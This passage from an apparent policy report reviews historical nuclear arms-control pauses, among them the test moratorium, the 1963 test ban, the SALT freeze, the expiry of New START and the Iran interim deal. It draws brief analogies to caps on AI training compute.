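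France complicated matters further because it had joined neither the moratorium nor the talks. On 13 February 1960, two days after Eisenhower's proposal, it exploded its first bomb in the Algerian Sahara, and it tested three more by April 1961. Soviet officials argued that France, as a NATO member, was testing on behalf of the whole alliance while the Soviet Union held back. This argument was partly an excuse, but the moratorium covered only three countries and could not reassure any of them about testing by a fourth.

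### Free to resume

Eisenhower had extended the American testing halt to the end of 1959, and the approaching date started a public argument. Nelson Rockefeller, the governor of New York, called for renewed testing, perhaps underground, as Time's *The Atom Nuclear Test Debate* reported. John McCone, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, would accept only a week-to-week extension, according to *U.S. A-TEST BAN* (1959), a newspaper report in Papers Past. In *Letter From McElroy to Eisenhower*, Secretary of Defense Neil McElroy told the president that he had ordered preparations for a limited series of tests from February 1960 and a larger one by the middle of the year.

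Eisenhower neither resumed testing nor renewed his promise not to test. In *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959), he declared the United States free to resume but promised to announce any resumption beforehand. From then on the halt had no end date, and it continued because neither side wanted the blame for ending it. American intelligence later concluded that in early 1961 Soviet leaders were probably waiting for the United States to test first.

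On 10 July 1961 Khrushchev told his nuclear scientists that tests would resume in the autumn, as Wellerstein (2021) recounts in *An unearthly spectacle*. The physicist Andrei Sakharov objected and received a furious rebuke. Wellerstein thinks the Berlin crisis was the main cause, along with Khrushchev's wish to look tough to Kennedy, the new US president. The Soviet government announced its decision on 30 August and exploded the first bomb two days later. About 45 tests followed in 65 days.

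### How long the Soviet Union had prepared

Kennedy accused the Soviet Union of preparing in secret for many months while its diplomats negotiated. The evidence mostly supports him, though different preparations began at different times. The State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (1961) dated the decision to resume testing to late July, which was somewhat too late, but judged that work at the test sites had been under way for many months. In November, according to the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*, the intelligence briefer Herbert Scoville told senior officials that the logistical preparations probably went back to the spring and the heavy build-up in the north to July. Weapon design had continued vigorously since 1958.

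Russian sources published decades later point to an even earlier start. According to Khalturin and colleagues, the Soviet Union used the moratorium to build a new area at Novaya Zemlya for atmospheric explosions of around 100 megatons. But the scientists designed and built the largest bomb of the series less than four months after the July meeting, using a casing left over from a project the government had abandoned. The bomb's yield was at least 50 megatons, more than 3,300 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

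This preparation did not violate the moratorium, which covered only explosions, and Eisenhower had said openly that American laboratories would continue their research. But the Americans were less prepared than the Soviets to resume testing. They resumed underground tests within two weeks but needed until April 1962 to start an atmospheric series.

Kennedy argued in a televised address, the White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), that a free society could not keep its best scientists working on an experiment that might never take place. He concluded that the United States knew enough "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium".

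Inspections to detect explosions would not have solved this problem either. At the November meeting Glenn Seaborg, who now chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, worried that the Soviet Union could sign a full ban, prepare for several years and then test again. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, asked whether the treaty could forbid such preparations, but nobody present could think of a clause that would.

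The surge that Finke fears when an AI cap lapses is the same problem. AI companies would find it easier to stay ready than Kennedy's laboratories, because they would still need their chips and engineers to serve existing customers.

The moratorium slowed weapons development while it lasted. By late 1961, according to a letter from Seaborg to Kennedy, American laboratories had gone about as far as they could with the data from their 1958 tests. But much of the delay was temporary. Atmospheric tests at Novaya Zemlya released about 21 megatons in 1957 and 1958, and about 219 megatons in 1961 and 1962.

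### Banning what each side could detect

After 1961 the Kennedy administration was willing to pause tests during negotiations but not to promise an open-ended halt. In *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada* (1963), Kennedy postponed some underground tests during talks in January but kept the test site ready. In June he announced that the United States would not be the first to resume tests in the atmosphere. He limited the promise to atmospheric tests because American instruments could detect a violation there.

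Kennedy still hoped for a full ban, and the State Department's *Editorial Note* on his June speech describes the coming Moscow talks as a search for one. The negotiators instead left underground tests out of the treaty, so it did not require inspectors on Soviet soil. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* recounts that they then finished in 12 days. They could move this quickly because they no longer had to settle the question of inspections, which five years of talks had failed to resolve.

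Tests in the remaining environments were much easier to detect. Aircraft could collect radioactive debris from an atmospheric explosion far outside the country responsible, underwater microphones could pick up explosions at sea, and the United States was about to launch satellites to watch for tests in space. Kennedy (1963), in *Televised Address on Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, told Americans that the treaty covered only tests the United States could police itself. The treaty created no control posts, inspectors or international body.

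The three governments signed the treaty on 5 August 1963, and it entered into force in October. It has no end date, and a party can withdraw on three months' notice after extraordinary events. Underground tests are lawful as long as their radioactive debris stays within the testing country's borders. In the preamble, the parties say they seek an end to all tests and intend to keep negotiating, but they set no deadline.

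### What the ban stopped and what it moved underground

Both superpowers obeyed the ban on atmospheric tests and continued testing underground. The Soviet figures below combine the underground total from Khalturin and colleagues with the usual count of all Soviet tests. The American figures are rounded.

| Country | Tests to the end of 1962 | Of these, not underground | Tests from 1963 until its last |
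|---|---|---|---|
| United States | about 300 | about 215 | about 730, to 1992 |
| Soviet Union | 221 | 219 | 494, to 1990 |

The United States and the Soviet Union both tested more often, on average, in the decades after the 1963 treaty than in the years before it. The Soviet total includes more than a hundred explosions for civilian purposes, such as excavation, which the treaty also required to be underground. France and China did not join the treaty and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

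The treaty achieved more than the number of explosions indicates. At Novaya Zemlya, 85 atmospheric tests had released about 240 megatons. The 39 underground tests that followed released only about 25 megatons, and the rock held most of the radioactive material, although some tests leaked substantially. Sakharov believed that the treaty had saved hundreds of thousands of lives, possibly millions, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*. His estimate depends on how much testing would otherwise have continued and on the assumption that even tiny doses of radiation cause some deaths, but the treaty had a real benefit even if the estimate is too high.

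The treaty did much less to limit weapons. Underground tests were slower and more expensive, and the largest bombs were difficult to test that way, but engineers adapted. In 1973 the Soviet Union set off a group of underground charges with a combined yield of about 4.2 megatons.

A cap on training compute alone would similarly push developers towards better algorithms, which are harder to observe than compute. The cap might still be worthwhile, as the end of atmospheric testing was.

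### The long wait for a full ban

In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which banned underground weapons tests above 150 kilotons, ten times the Hiroshima bomb, from the end of March 1976. The dispute shifted from detecting tests to measuring their size. American critics accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit, and the treaty remained stalled in the Senate during the Reagan administration, as Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* describes. In 1988, each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site. The treaty entered into force in 1990 with stronger verification rules.

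Talks from 1977 to 1980 on a full test ban failed. In 1985 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, tried another unilateral moratorium, but the United States did not join, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1987. It took the end of the Cold War for both countries to stop. Gorbachev declared a new one-year halt in 1991, and the United States stopped testing the following year.

This time the halts led to a treaty. Negotiations began in Geneva in January 1994 and gained momentum after states extended the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely in 1995, according to *30 years later* (Hall, 2026). France and China insisted on a few final tests first. The Geneva conference worked by consensus, so India blocked the text by refusing to accept it. Supporters then took it to the United Nations General Assembly, which adopted it in September 1996.

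They could not bypass the treaty's condition for entry into force. All 44 countries named in an annex, chosen because they had nuclear reactors, must ratify the treaty. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and China has signed but not ratified it. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified it in 2000 and revoked its ratification in 2023. By September 2026, 179 countries had ratified the treaty, but it was no closer to meeting the condition.

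Part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty already operates, although the treaty is not in force. A preparatory organisation in Vienna runs a worldwide network of seismic, sound and radiation sensors, which detected all six North Korean nuclear tests. But it cannot send inspectors to a suspicious site until the treaty enters into force. Governments can therefore build and test a system for checking an agreement before the agreement binds them, although the most intrusive checks may have to wait until it does.

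### Testing policy in 2025 and 2026

The large nuclear powers have relied on voluntary halts to nuclear testing since the 1990s. In October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered the Department of War to begin testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein 2025) pointed out that the Department of Energy is responsible for testing warheads and constantly does so without nuclear explosions. Some people took the order to mean explosive tests and others took it to mean missile flights, and statements from the vice president and the secretary of defense did not settle which he meant.

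The United States would gain little from resuming nuclear tests. Experts quoted in Losey's *Experts* (2025) expected other countries to follow and use the opportunity to catch up. The United States has more data from past tests than any other country, so a general halt preserves its advantage.

Suspicion has nevertheless returned. American officials allege that China is secretly conducting decoupled tests, the method of cheating that Latter described in 1959. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reported an American experiment meant to improve detection of such tests. The Russian government blames the United States for keeping the full ban out of force. In September 2026, the Russian newspaper Kommersant described the voluntary moratorium itself as in doubt in *Договор, не испытанный временем*.

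### A first step or a substitute

The partial ban may have helped bring about a full one, or it may have removed the reason to pursue one. Some supporters of testing had considered the second possibility years earlier. In July 1958 Edward Teller, a leading designer of the hydrogen bomb, and Willard Libby, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, feared that public opinion would force the United States to stop testing altogether. A State Department paper records their suggestion that governments could avoid this by limiting fallout, or by banning it and allowing everyone to test underground. The 1963 treaty closely resembled the proposal to allow only underground tests.

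The 1963 treaty eased worldwide anxiety about fallout (National Security Archive, 2003). Protest against testing declined in the following years, partly for that reason and partly because the Cuban missile crisis had passed and the war in Vietnam soon occupied many of the same activists. Military leaders had also made continued underground testing a condition of their support for the treaty, so its ratification strengthened the programme that a full ban would have to end.

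But the critics need to show that a full ban was available in 1963, and the evidence for that is weak. Years of intense protest had not resolved the dispute over inspections. If the negotiators had insisted on a full ban, they would probably have left Moscow without a treaty, and atmospheric tests might have continued. The partial ban was therefore worth having, even though it made the next step less urgent.

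The 1963 treaty could have done more to move its parties towards a full ban. It could have capped the size of underground tests from the beginning, or required the parties to meet after a few years and report on progress towards a full ban. Without such terms, a government content with underground testing could let the talks drag on. In January 1991 other parties tried to amend the treaty into a full ban. Any amendment needed the consent of all three original parties, and the United States and Britain refused.

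## The five-year missile freeze of 1972 and the expiry of New START in 2026

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Interim Agreement, which froze the number of their long-range missile launchers for five years while they negotiated a lasting treaty. That treaty came late and never entered into force, but both governments largely kept to agreed limits until 1986. New START, the last treaty to limit the same weapons, expired in February 2026, when nobody was negotiating a replacement.

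### A freeze on launchers

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in November 1969 and soon stalled over how to limit offensive missiles. The American and Soviet governments broke the deadlock in May 1971 by agreeing to conclude a full treaty on missile defences but only a partial limit on offensive weapons, according to *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks*, an overview by the nuclear security non-profit NTI. President Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty and the Interim Agreement together on 26 May 1972. The Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021) describes the missile freeze as a "holding action" that would provide time for further talks.

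The limits applied to launchers, meaning the silos that hold land-based missiles and the tubes that hold missiles on submarines. Neither side could start building new silos for intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972, though each could finish those already under construction. Each side could add submarine launchers up to a ceiling, but had to dismantle an older launcher for each one it added.

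| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Silos, including those under construction | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers at signing | 656 | 740 |
| Ceiling on submarine launchers | 710 | 950 |
| Ceiling on modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |

Because new submarine launchers had to replace old ones, the combined totals would stay at about 1,710 for the United States and 2,358 for the Soviet Union. The freeze preserved a Soviet lead of nearly 40%. The American government could accept this because it had more warheads and bombers and no plans to build more silos. Under Article VII, the limits also would not prejudice the terms of a later treaty. Unequal numbers were easier to accept for five years than permanently, and negotiating equal ones would have taken much longer.

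The negotiators left several disputes open and recorded their positions in unilateral statements. The Soviet delegation claimed a right to more submarines if America's NATO allies built more, and the Americans rejected the claim. The United States had wanted to ban mobile land-based missiles, which are hard for satellites to count. It dropped this demand so that the agreement could be signed, but warned that it would regard any deployment of such missiles as inconsistent with the agreement's objectives.

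The dispute over "heavy" missiles caused the most trouble. The agreement barred both sides from converting silos for light missiles into silos for heavy ones, but they could not agree on what made a missile heavy. The United States announced its own definition, based on the volume of the largest existing light missile. The Soviet Union later replaced many light missiles with the much larger SS-19. American critics called this a violation, but their legal case was weak because the Soviet Union had never accepted the American definition.

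### Satellites, a commission and an end date

Each side monitored the other by "national technical means", mainly satellites. Both promised not to interfere with these or deliberately hide weapons from them. The agreement did not provide for inspectors, whom the Soviet Union would have refused. Silos take a long time to build and submarines have to leave port, so satellites could count both fairly well.

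The parties took questions that satellite pictures could not settle to the Standing Consultative Commission, a private forum set up under the ABM Treaty. There they worked out how to dismantle old launchers, and both sides raised complaints. In 1976, for example, Soviet officials acknowledged in the commission that they were late in dismantling about forty old silos, and they then finished the work.

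Under Article VIII, the freeze would last five years unless a fuller agreement replaced it sooner. Either country could withdraw with six months' notice, on the same terms as in the ABM Treaty. Article VII required both countries to continue "active negotiations" but set no timetable and no penalty for stalling, so the only pressure to reach a fuller agreement came from the freeze's end date.

The freeze started before it was legally in force. The Federation of American Scientists' *Interim Agreement* (1972), which reproduces the agreement's text and statements from the talks, includes an exchange in which both delegations agreed to observe the limits from the day of signature. Either side could end this arrangement by announcing that it would not ratify. The exchange served as provisional application for four months, until the agreement entered into force on 3 October.

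Nixon submitted the ABM Treaty to the Senate, where it needed a two-thirds majority, but sent the Interim Agreement to both houses of Congress for a joint resolution, which needed only simple majorities. In a letter published by the U.S. Department of State, the secretary of state attributed the choice to the agreement's limited scope and duration. The House approved it by 330 votes to 7, according to Voteview's *92nd Congress > House > Vote 566*, and the Senate by 88 to 2, well over the two-thirds a treaty would have needed. One senator used the joint resolution to attach demands about what should come next.

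### More warheads on each missile

Under a limit on launchers, each side can still put more warheads on every missile, much as developers can still improve their algorithms under a cap on training compute. Engineers had recently learned to fit one missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), warheads that could each strike a different target. The American Minuteman III carried three, and the submarine-launched Poseidon usually carried about ten.

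The 1979 launcher figures below come from data the two governments exchanged that year. The warhead figures are Pentagon estimates from the time and include bombs and missiles carried by aircraft, which the freeze did not cover.

| | 1972 | 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| American missile launchers | 1,710 | 1,710 |
| Soviet missile launchers | about 2,358 | 2,348 |
| American warheads | about 5,700 | about 9,200 |
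| Soviet warheads | about 2,500 | about 5,000 |

The freeze held launcher numbers steady while American warheads grew by about 60% and Soviet warheads doubled, but it did not cause most of that growth. Russian Life's *SALT I Treaty* (2007) notes that American missile numbers had been level since 1967. The United States first tested MIRVs in 1968, deployed them in 1970, and was already fitting them to its missiles when the talks began to make progress. Soviet designers had also started work on MIRVs before the signing, although they did not flight-test them until 1973.

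The negotiators missed a chance to stop MIRVs. The talks were due to open in autumn 1968 but began a year late, after the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia. The encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties* notes that the United States successfully tested MIRVs during that year, about five years ahead of the Soviet Union. In 1970 each side proposed a ban that suited its own position. The American version banned tests, which would have stopped the Soviet Union from catching up, and required on-site inspections. The Soviet version allowed tests but banned production, which would have ended the American lead.

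The original military reason for MIRVs also disappeared. In a speech in the Congressional Record, Senator Edmund Muskie noted that many of the new systems, including MIRVs, were meant to overwhelm a large missile defence. The ABM Treaty had just restricted such defences to a low level, so Muskie had hoped both sides would suspend work on these systems, but both continued.

The freeze did encourage some new weapons, because military leaders wanted something in return for supporting it. Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 1972, worried about the Soviet lead in launchers. He recalled in *The United States and SALT* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1979) that he backed the agreement because Nixon had firmly committed to modernising American forces. Within weeks of the signing, the Pentagon asked Congress for money to develop a long-range cruise missile for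 submarines, a weapon the freeze did not restrict.

The freeze probably kept the arsenals smaller than they would otherwise have been, but it is hard to say by how much, because that depends on what the Soviet Union would have built without it. The Soviet Union had added more than 200 silos a year in the late 1960s, though its building had slowed by 1972. Without a limit, it might have returned to that pace, and each new silo could later have held a missile with several warheads.

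### Pressure for a second agreement

Seventeen days before the signing, the chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, stated that failure to reach a fuller agreement within five years could jeopardise America's supreme interests. He said this would be grounds for leaving the ABM Treaty. The Soviet Union wanted to keep that treaty, so the threat gave it a reason to negotiate.

The five years passed without a fuller agreement, and the United States stayed in the ABM Treaty. By then it had shut down its only missile defence site and had little to gain from withdrawing. The threat to withdraw would have worked only if Moscow believed that Washington would rather leave than stay.

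Senator Henry Jackson put pressure on the American side instead. The Nixon administration argued that better technology made up for having fewer launchers, but Jackson replied that "you cannot freeze technology", according to an article reprinted in the Congressional Record (1972). He argued that the Soviet Union would eventually build MIRVs too and then have both more launchers and comparable warheads. He was right, although the United States still had far more warheads at the end of the decade.

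Jackson's amendment to the joint resolution asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not leave the United States with limits "inferior to the limits provided for the Soviet Union". This was only a request, but as Arms Control Wonk (2009) explains, it put Jackson in a position to judge the next agreement, and a treaty would need the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. In practice, Congress had settled one of the main terms of the next agreement before talks began.

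President Ford and Brezhnev met that demand at Vladivostok in November 1974 by agreeing on equal ceilings of 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, of which 1,320 could be missiles with MIRVs. The Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *SALT Two Joint Draft Text* (1975) shows that the negotiators had a joint draft by November 1975, nearly two years before the freeze was due to end. They then could not agree on American cruise missiles and the Soviet Backfire bomber. President Carter took office in 1977 and proposed much deeper cuts, which the Soviet leadership rejected.

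The Interim Agreement expired on 3 October 1977. In the preceding days, each government had announced that it would keep to the limits while the talks continued, provided the other did the same. These were separate political commitments with no end date, and the Carter administration argued that they did not need a vote in Congress. Keeping to the limits was easy because neither side urgently wanted more launchers and both expected the new treaty soon.

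### SALT II and its short-lived protocol

Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. It was meant to last until the end of 1985. The overall ceiling would start at 2,400 and fall to 2,250, with further ceilings on missiles with MIRVs. The treaty also restricted how many warheads each type of missile could carry.

Satellites could not see how many warheads a missile had under its nose cone, so the negotiators agreed on rules for counting them. Once either side had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type would count as having them. Each would count as carrying the largest number of warheads released in a test of that type, which was seven for the American Trident C-4. The rules could overstate what a missile carried, but each side could apply them by watching the other's tests.

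The most difficult issues went into a protocol that would expire at the end of 1981, four years before the treaty did. It banned the deployment of mobile intercontinental missile launchers and of land- or sea-launched cruise missiles with a range above 600 kilometres. The protocol was, in effect, another interim agreement inside the treaty. American critics feared that its limits would become permanent.

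The protocol was easy to accept because it would expire before the United States was ready to deploy the weapons it covered. The Pentagon could keep developing them in the meantime. American cruise missiles reached Europe in 1983, and the Soviet Union deployed a mobile intercontinental missile in 1985. The protocol let the negotiators finish the treaty, but it would have delayed few weapons even if it had entered into force.

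SALT II, the treaty meant to replace the 1972 freeze, never entered into force. President Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote in January 1980, after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Both governments nevertheless said they would not undercut the treaty. President Reagan, who had campaigned against SALT II, continued this policy and in 1985 ordered the dismantling of a missile submarine to stay within limits that no legislature had approved.

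In May 1986 Reagan announced that future American decisions would depend on the Soviet threat and "not on standards contained in the SALT structure", as quoted in *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. He accused the Soviet Union of violations, including its new mobile missile. He also said that he expected no appreciable growth in American forces and would not deploy more launchers or missile warheads than the Soviet Union. That November the United States exceeded one of the SALT II ceilings by equipping another bomber with cruise missiles. The next treaty, START, was signed in 1991 and took effect in 1994.

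### The end of New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also capped deployed and non-deployed launchers at a combined 800, so that neither side could keep a large reserve ready for a quick expansion. Inspectors could visit bases and count the warheads on a chosen missile, which satellites could not do in the 1970s.

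New START entered into force in February 2011 for ten years and allowed one extension of up to five. In 2020 President Trump proposed a shorter extension, on condition that Russia accept new verification measures and a freeze on all warheads, but the two governments did not agree. Two weeks after President Biden took office, the United States and Russia agreed to extend the treaty by the full five years, two days before it was due to expire. That used up the only extension, so keeping the limits legally binding beyond February 2026 would have required a new agreement.

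New START inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, demanding that the United States stop supporting Ukraine and that Britain and France join future arms control talks. Russia stopped sharing data, and the United States then did the same. The numerical limits largely held without these checks. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that American officials still judged that Russia had not gone far above the limits, though they thought it might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of 2024.

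In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe New START's main limits for one more year if the United States did the same, but he did not offer to restore inspections. Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that negotiators also discussed a six-month understanding in Abu Dhabi around the time the treaty expired. Asked about it later that month, a senior State Department official said, "I know of no such agreement" (Liang, Kimball and Flatoff, *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*).

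American officials had substantive objections to the old limits. Air Force general Andrew Gebara (2026) told Congress that Russia had about 2,000 shorter-range nuclear weapons, which New START did not cover. The treaty also did not cover China, which is expanding its arsenal. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, called a treaty with only one nuclear power "simply inappropriate", according to RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster. Schneider (2026), in *No Extension of the New START Treaty*, adds that Russia had already stopped implementing the treaty, so the limits would have restrained only the United States.

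Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned senators that Russia could add warheads faster if both countries abandoned the limits. Her argument seems stronger for a one-year pledge. The United States could have used the year to prepare for talks or for an expansion, and could have dropped the pledge if Russia broke it. The objections about China and shorter-range weapons are better reasons to want a different treaty than to refuse a short pledge while one is negotiated. But without inspections, the United States would have had to rely on satellites and other intelligence to detect whether Russia was adding warheads.

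### What both sides have done since

Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament on 11 February 2026 that Russia would keep to the limits as long as the United States did. The American government has made no similar promise. DiNanno said the United States had spare nuclear capacity that it could use if the president ordered it.

Both countries could add many warheads without building any missiles. The Federation of American Scientists estimates the increases as follows.

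| Where the extra warheads would go | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | up to 400 | about 400 |
| Submarines | about 400 to 500 | 200 to 300 |
| Bombers | up to 800 | hundreds |

Crews could load the American bombers within days or weeks, while changes to submarines would take many months. Adding warheads to all the land-based missiles would take a great deal of time and labour. Under the limits, both militaries had kept these weapons off the launchers without destroying them, so they were free to load them once the limits expired.

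The United States has taken some steps that would make an increase easier. Congress provided $62 million to reopen submarine launch tubes that the navy had disabled under New START, and allowed the work to begin in March 2026. The War Zone's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads* reports that the US Air Force has said it could do both if directed. The Air Force also tested a missile with two unarmed re-entry vehicles on 3 March. That test is weak evidence of a new policy, because it had been scheduled years earlier, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Test Launches Unarmed ICBM with Two Reentry Vehicles* (2026).

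The Russian state outlet Vesti reported that Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy in Geneva, complained about these preparations in July but acknowledged that Washington was not yet talking about directly increasing its warhead numbers. Both countries may therefore have stayed within the old limits for at least some months, but outsiders cannot be sure because neither side shares the data needed to confirm this.

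Talks on new limits had not begun by late September, when the Kremlin's spokesman said they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). On 19 November, Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

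More encouragingly, Xi's statement did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it joins arms control talks (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). That could be a change of position or just an omission. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000, so an equal limit would either let China expand greatly or require the other two to make enormous cuts.

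### Why the limits survived in 1977

No treaty limit on long-range nuclear weapons was in force between October 1977 and December 1994, although the Federation of American Scientists describes 2026 as the first time since 1972 without one. For the first nine years of that gap, the United States and the Soviet Union relied on promises instead.

Those promises had a clear purpose because in 1977 both governments had already accepted the outline of a new treaty and were close to finishing it. They were also close to a new treaty when START expired in December 2009. Presidents Obama and Medvedev said they would continue to work in the spirit of START, and they signed New START four months later. In 2026 there was no draft treaty for such a promise to protect, and the American government wanted to change which weapons and countries the limits covered.

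The two sides also had better ways to verify compliance in 1977 than in 2026. Satellites could count launchers, and the ABM Treaty still prohibited interfering with those satellites after the Interim Agreement ended. New START's main limit was on deployed warheads, and on-site inspections had stopped almost six years before it expired. The treaty's ban on interfering with satellites ended along with its limits.

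## The interim nuclear deal with Iran, 2013 to 2025

In November 2013 Iran agreed to freeze most of its nuclear programme for six months in return for limited sanctions relief. During that time it would negotiate a lasting settlement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. The negotiators needed two extensions, but both sides kept to the interim terms, and in July 2015 they concluded a comprehensive agreement.

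Most limits in the new agreement were also temporary, though they ran for much longer. The United States left in 2018, and Iran later exceeded the main limits. In 2025 Britain, France and Germany used a procedure called snapback to restore United Nations sanctions, shortly before their right to do so expired.

### What each side gave

The dispute was mainly about enrichment, which uses centrifuges to raise the share of the isotope uranium-235 in uranium. Power reactors usually need uranium with less than 5% uranium-235, and weapons need about 90%. Iran was also making 20% uranium, which it said was fuel for a research reactor in Tehran. Enriching uranium to 20% takes about nine-tenths of the work needed to reach weapons grade, according to *Iran*, a report for the US Congress (Katzman, Kerr and colleagues, 2015). By late 2013 Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges at its two main enrichment plants,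 Natanz and Fordow, and was using roughly half of them to enrich uranium.

Iran had suspended enrichment once before, in 2003, under an agreement with Britain, France and Germany that broke down in 2005. The UN Security Council later ordered Iran to stop enriching and imposed sanctions, and the United States and the European Union added their own. By 2013 Iran's oil exports had fallen by 60% in two years.

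Iran and the six powers set out the exchange in the four-page *Joint Plan of Action* (2013). Each side called its steps "voluntary measures", so the plan was a political commitment. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, would check that Iran carried out its steps. The earlier inspection intervals below come from the Arms Control Association's *Implementation of the Joint Plan of Action at a Glance*.

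| | Before the deal | Under the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest level of enrichment | 20% | 5% |
| Stock of 20% uranium gas | 209 kg | to be diluted or turned into oxide |
| New centrifuges | expanding | only to replace broken ones |
| Reactor under construction at Arak | nearing completion | no fuel and no further major parts |
| Inspectors' access to Natanz | every two weeks | daily |
| Inspectors' access to Fordow | weekly | daily |
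| Inspectors' access to Arak | every three months | monthly |

The Arak reactor mattered because its spent fuel would have contained plutonium, the other material used in nuclear weapons. Iran also let inspectors into its centrifuge workshops and uranium mines. A secret enrichment plant would need both centrifuges and uranium.

In return, the powers suspended sanctions on Iran's petrochemicals, precious metals and car industry, and promised not to impose new nuclear sanctions. They also released $4.2 billion of Iran's oil revenue, which sanctions had frozen in foreign banks. The schedule in The Iran Primer's *White House: Details of Implementing Iran Nuclear Deal* (2014) divided this money into eight payments.

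| Date in 2014 | Payment | Specific condition for the IAEA to confirm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | $550 million | |
| 1 March | $450 million | Iran has done half of the required dilution |
| 7 March | $550 million | |
| 10 April | $550 million | |
| 15 April | $450 million | Iran has done all of the required dilution |
| 14 May | $550 million | |
| 17 June | $550 million | |
| 20 July | $550 million | Iran has met all its commitments |

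Every payment also depended on Iran's general compliance. Half the money was still unpaid after the payment of 10 April, so Iran had a reason to keep complying until the last day.

### Why it held through two extensions

The first term would end on 20 July 2014, and the parties could renew it by mutual consent. They hoped to have a comprehensive agreement in operation by November. In July they still disagreed about how much enrichment Iran could keep, how long the limits would last and how quickly sanctions would end. They extended the deal to 24 November, then to 30 June 2015.

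Each extension required Iran to take further steps for the same money, so the extensions did not reward delay. Iran received an average of $700 million a month during both extensions, as it had during the first six months. In the first extension, it turned 25 kg of its uranium oxide enriched to 20% into reactor fuel and diluted its stock of very slightly enriched uranium. In the second, it processed another 35 kg of the oxide and accepted twice as many inspections of its centrifuge workshops, some without notice.

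The second extension also tightened a vague clause. The original text let Iran continue its "current enrichment R&D practices" without defining them precisely. The new terms named particular centrifuge models and barred each from its next stage of testing. Because the agreement was short-term and had a renewal date, the negotiators had a chance to fix its wording while it was still in force.

The deal also limited how much each side would lose if the other broke it. If Iran had cheated, the powers would have lost a few billion dollars' worth of leverage and could have restored the suspended sanctions. Iran still had its centrifuges and could have started enriching uranium to 20% again if the powers had stopped paying. With daily access, inspectors would probably have noticed a restart at a declared plant within days.

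Iran's strongest reason to keep negotiating was the sanctions that the deal left in place. About $100 billion of its foreign reserves stayed blocked or restricted, and its oil exports stayed at about 1 million barrels a day. The relief was also worth less than expected. American officials had forecast that the reopened trade would earn Iran about $2.5 billion in six months, but they later estimated that petrochemicals and cars had brought in only about $400 million. Iran's economy shrank by about 5% in 2013 and grew by about 1% in 2014. That improvement made the deal worth keeping, but Iran still needed a comprehensive agreement to recover properly.

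### What the inspectors found

The IAEA reported every month. Its *Status of Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2014) accounted for all 209.1 kg of uranium gas enriched to 20% that Iran had held when the deal took effect. Iran had diluted 108.4 kg and fed 100 kg into a process that turned it into oxide. The remaining 0.7 kg was under seal or in the inspectors' samples. Since the deal took effect, Iran had enriched no uranium above 5% at its declared plants and had made no further advances at Natanz, Fordow or Arak.

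The record on 5% enriched uranium was less clear. Iran could keep producing it but had to convert the new gas to oxide, which centrifuges cannot enrich. By the end of June 2015, Iran had produced 4,293 kg of the gas and fed 4,304 kg into its conversion plant, according to the IAEA's *Status of Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015). The stock of gas therefore stayed at about 7,500 kg. But the plant had produced only 260 kg of uranium as finished oxide, less than a tenth of the roughly 2,900 kg of uranium in the gas fed into it.

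Iran had met the limit on its stock of enriched uranium gas, which was the quantity the parties had agreed to measure. The risk was modest because Iran would have needed to turn the unfinished material back into gas before enriching it further, and inspectors were watching. The case is still a useful warning about measuring the input to a process when the purpose depends on the output.

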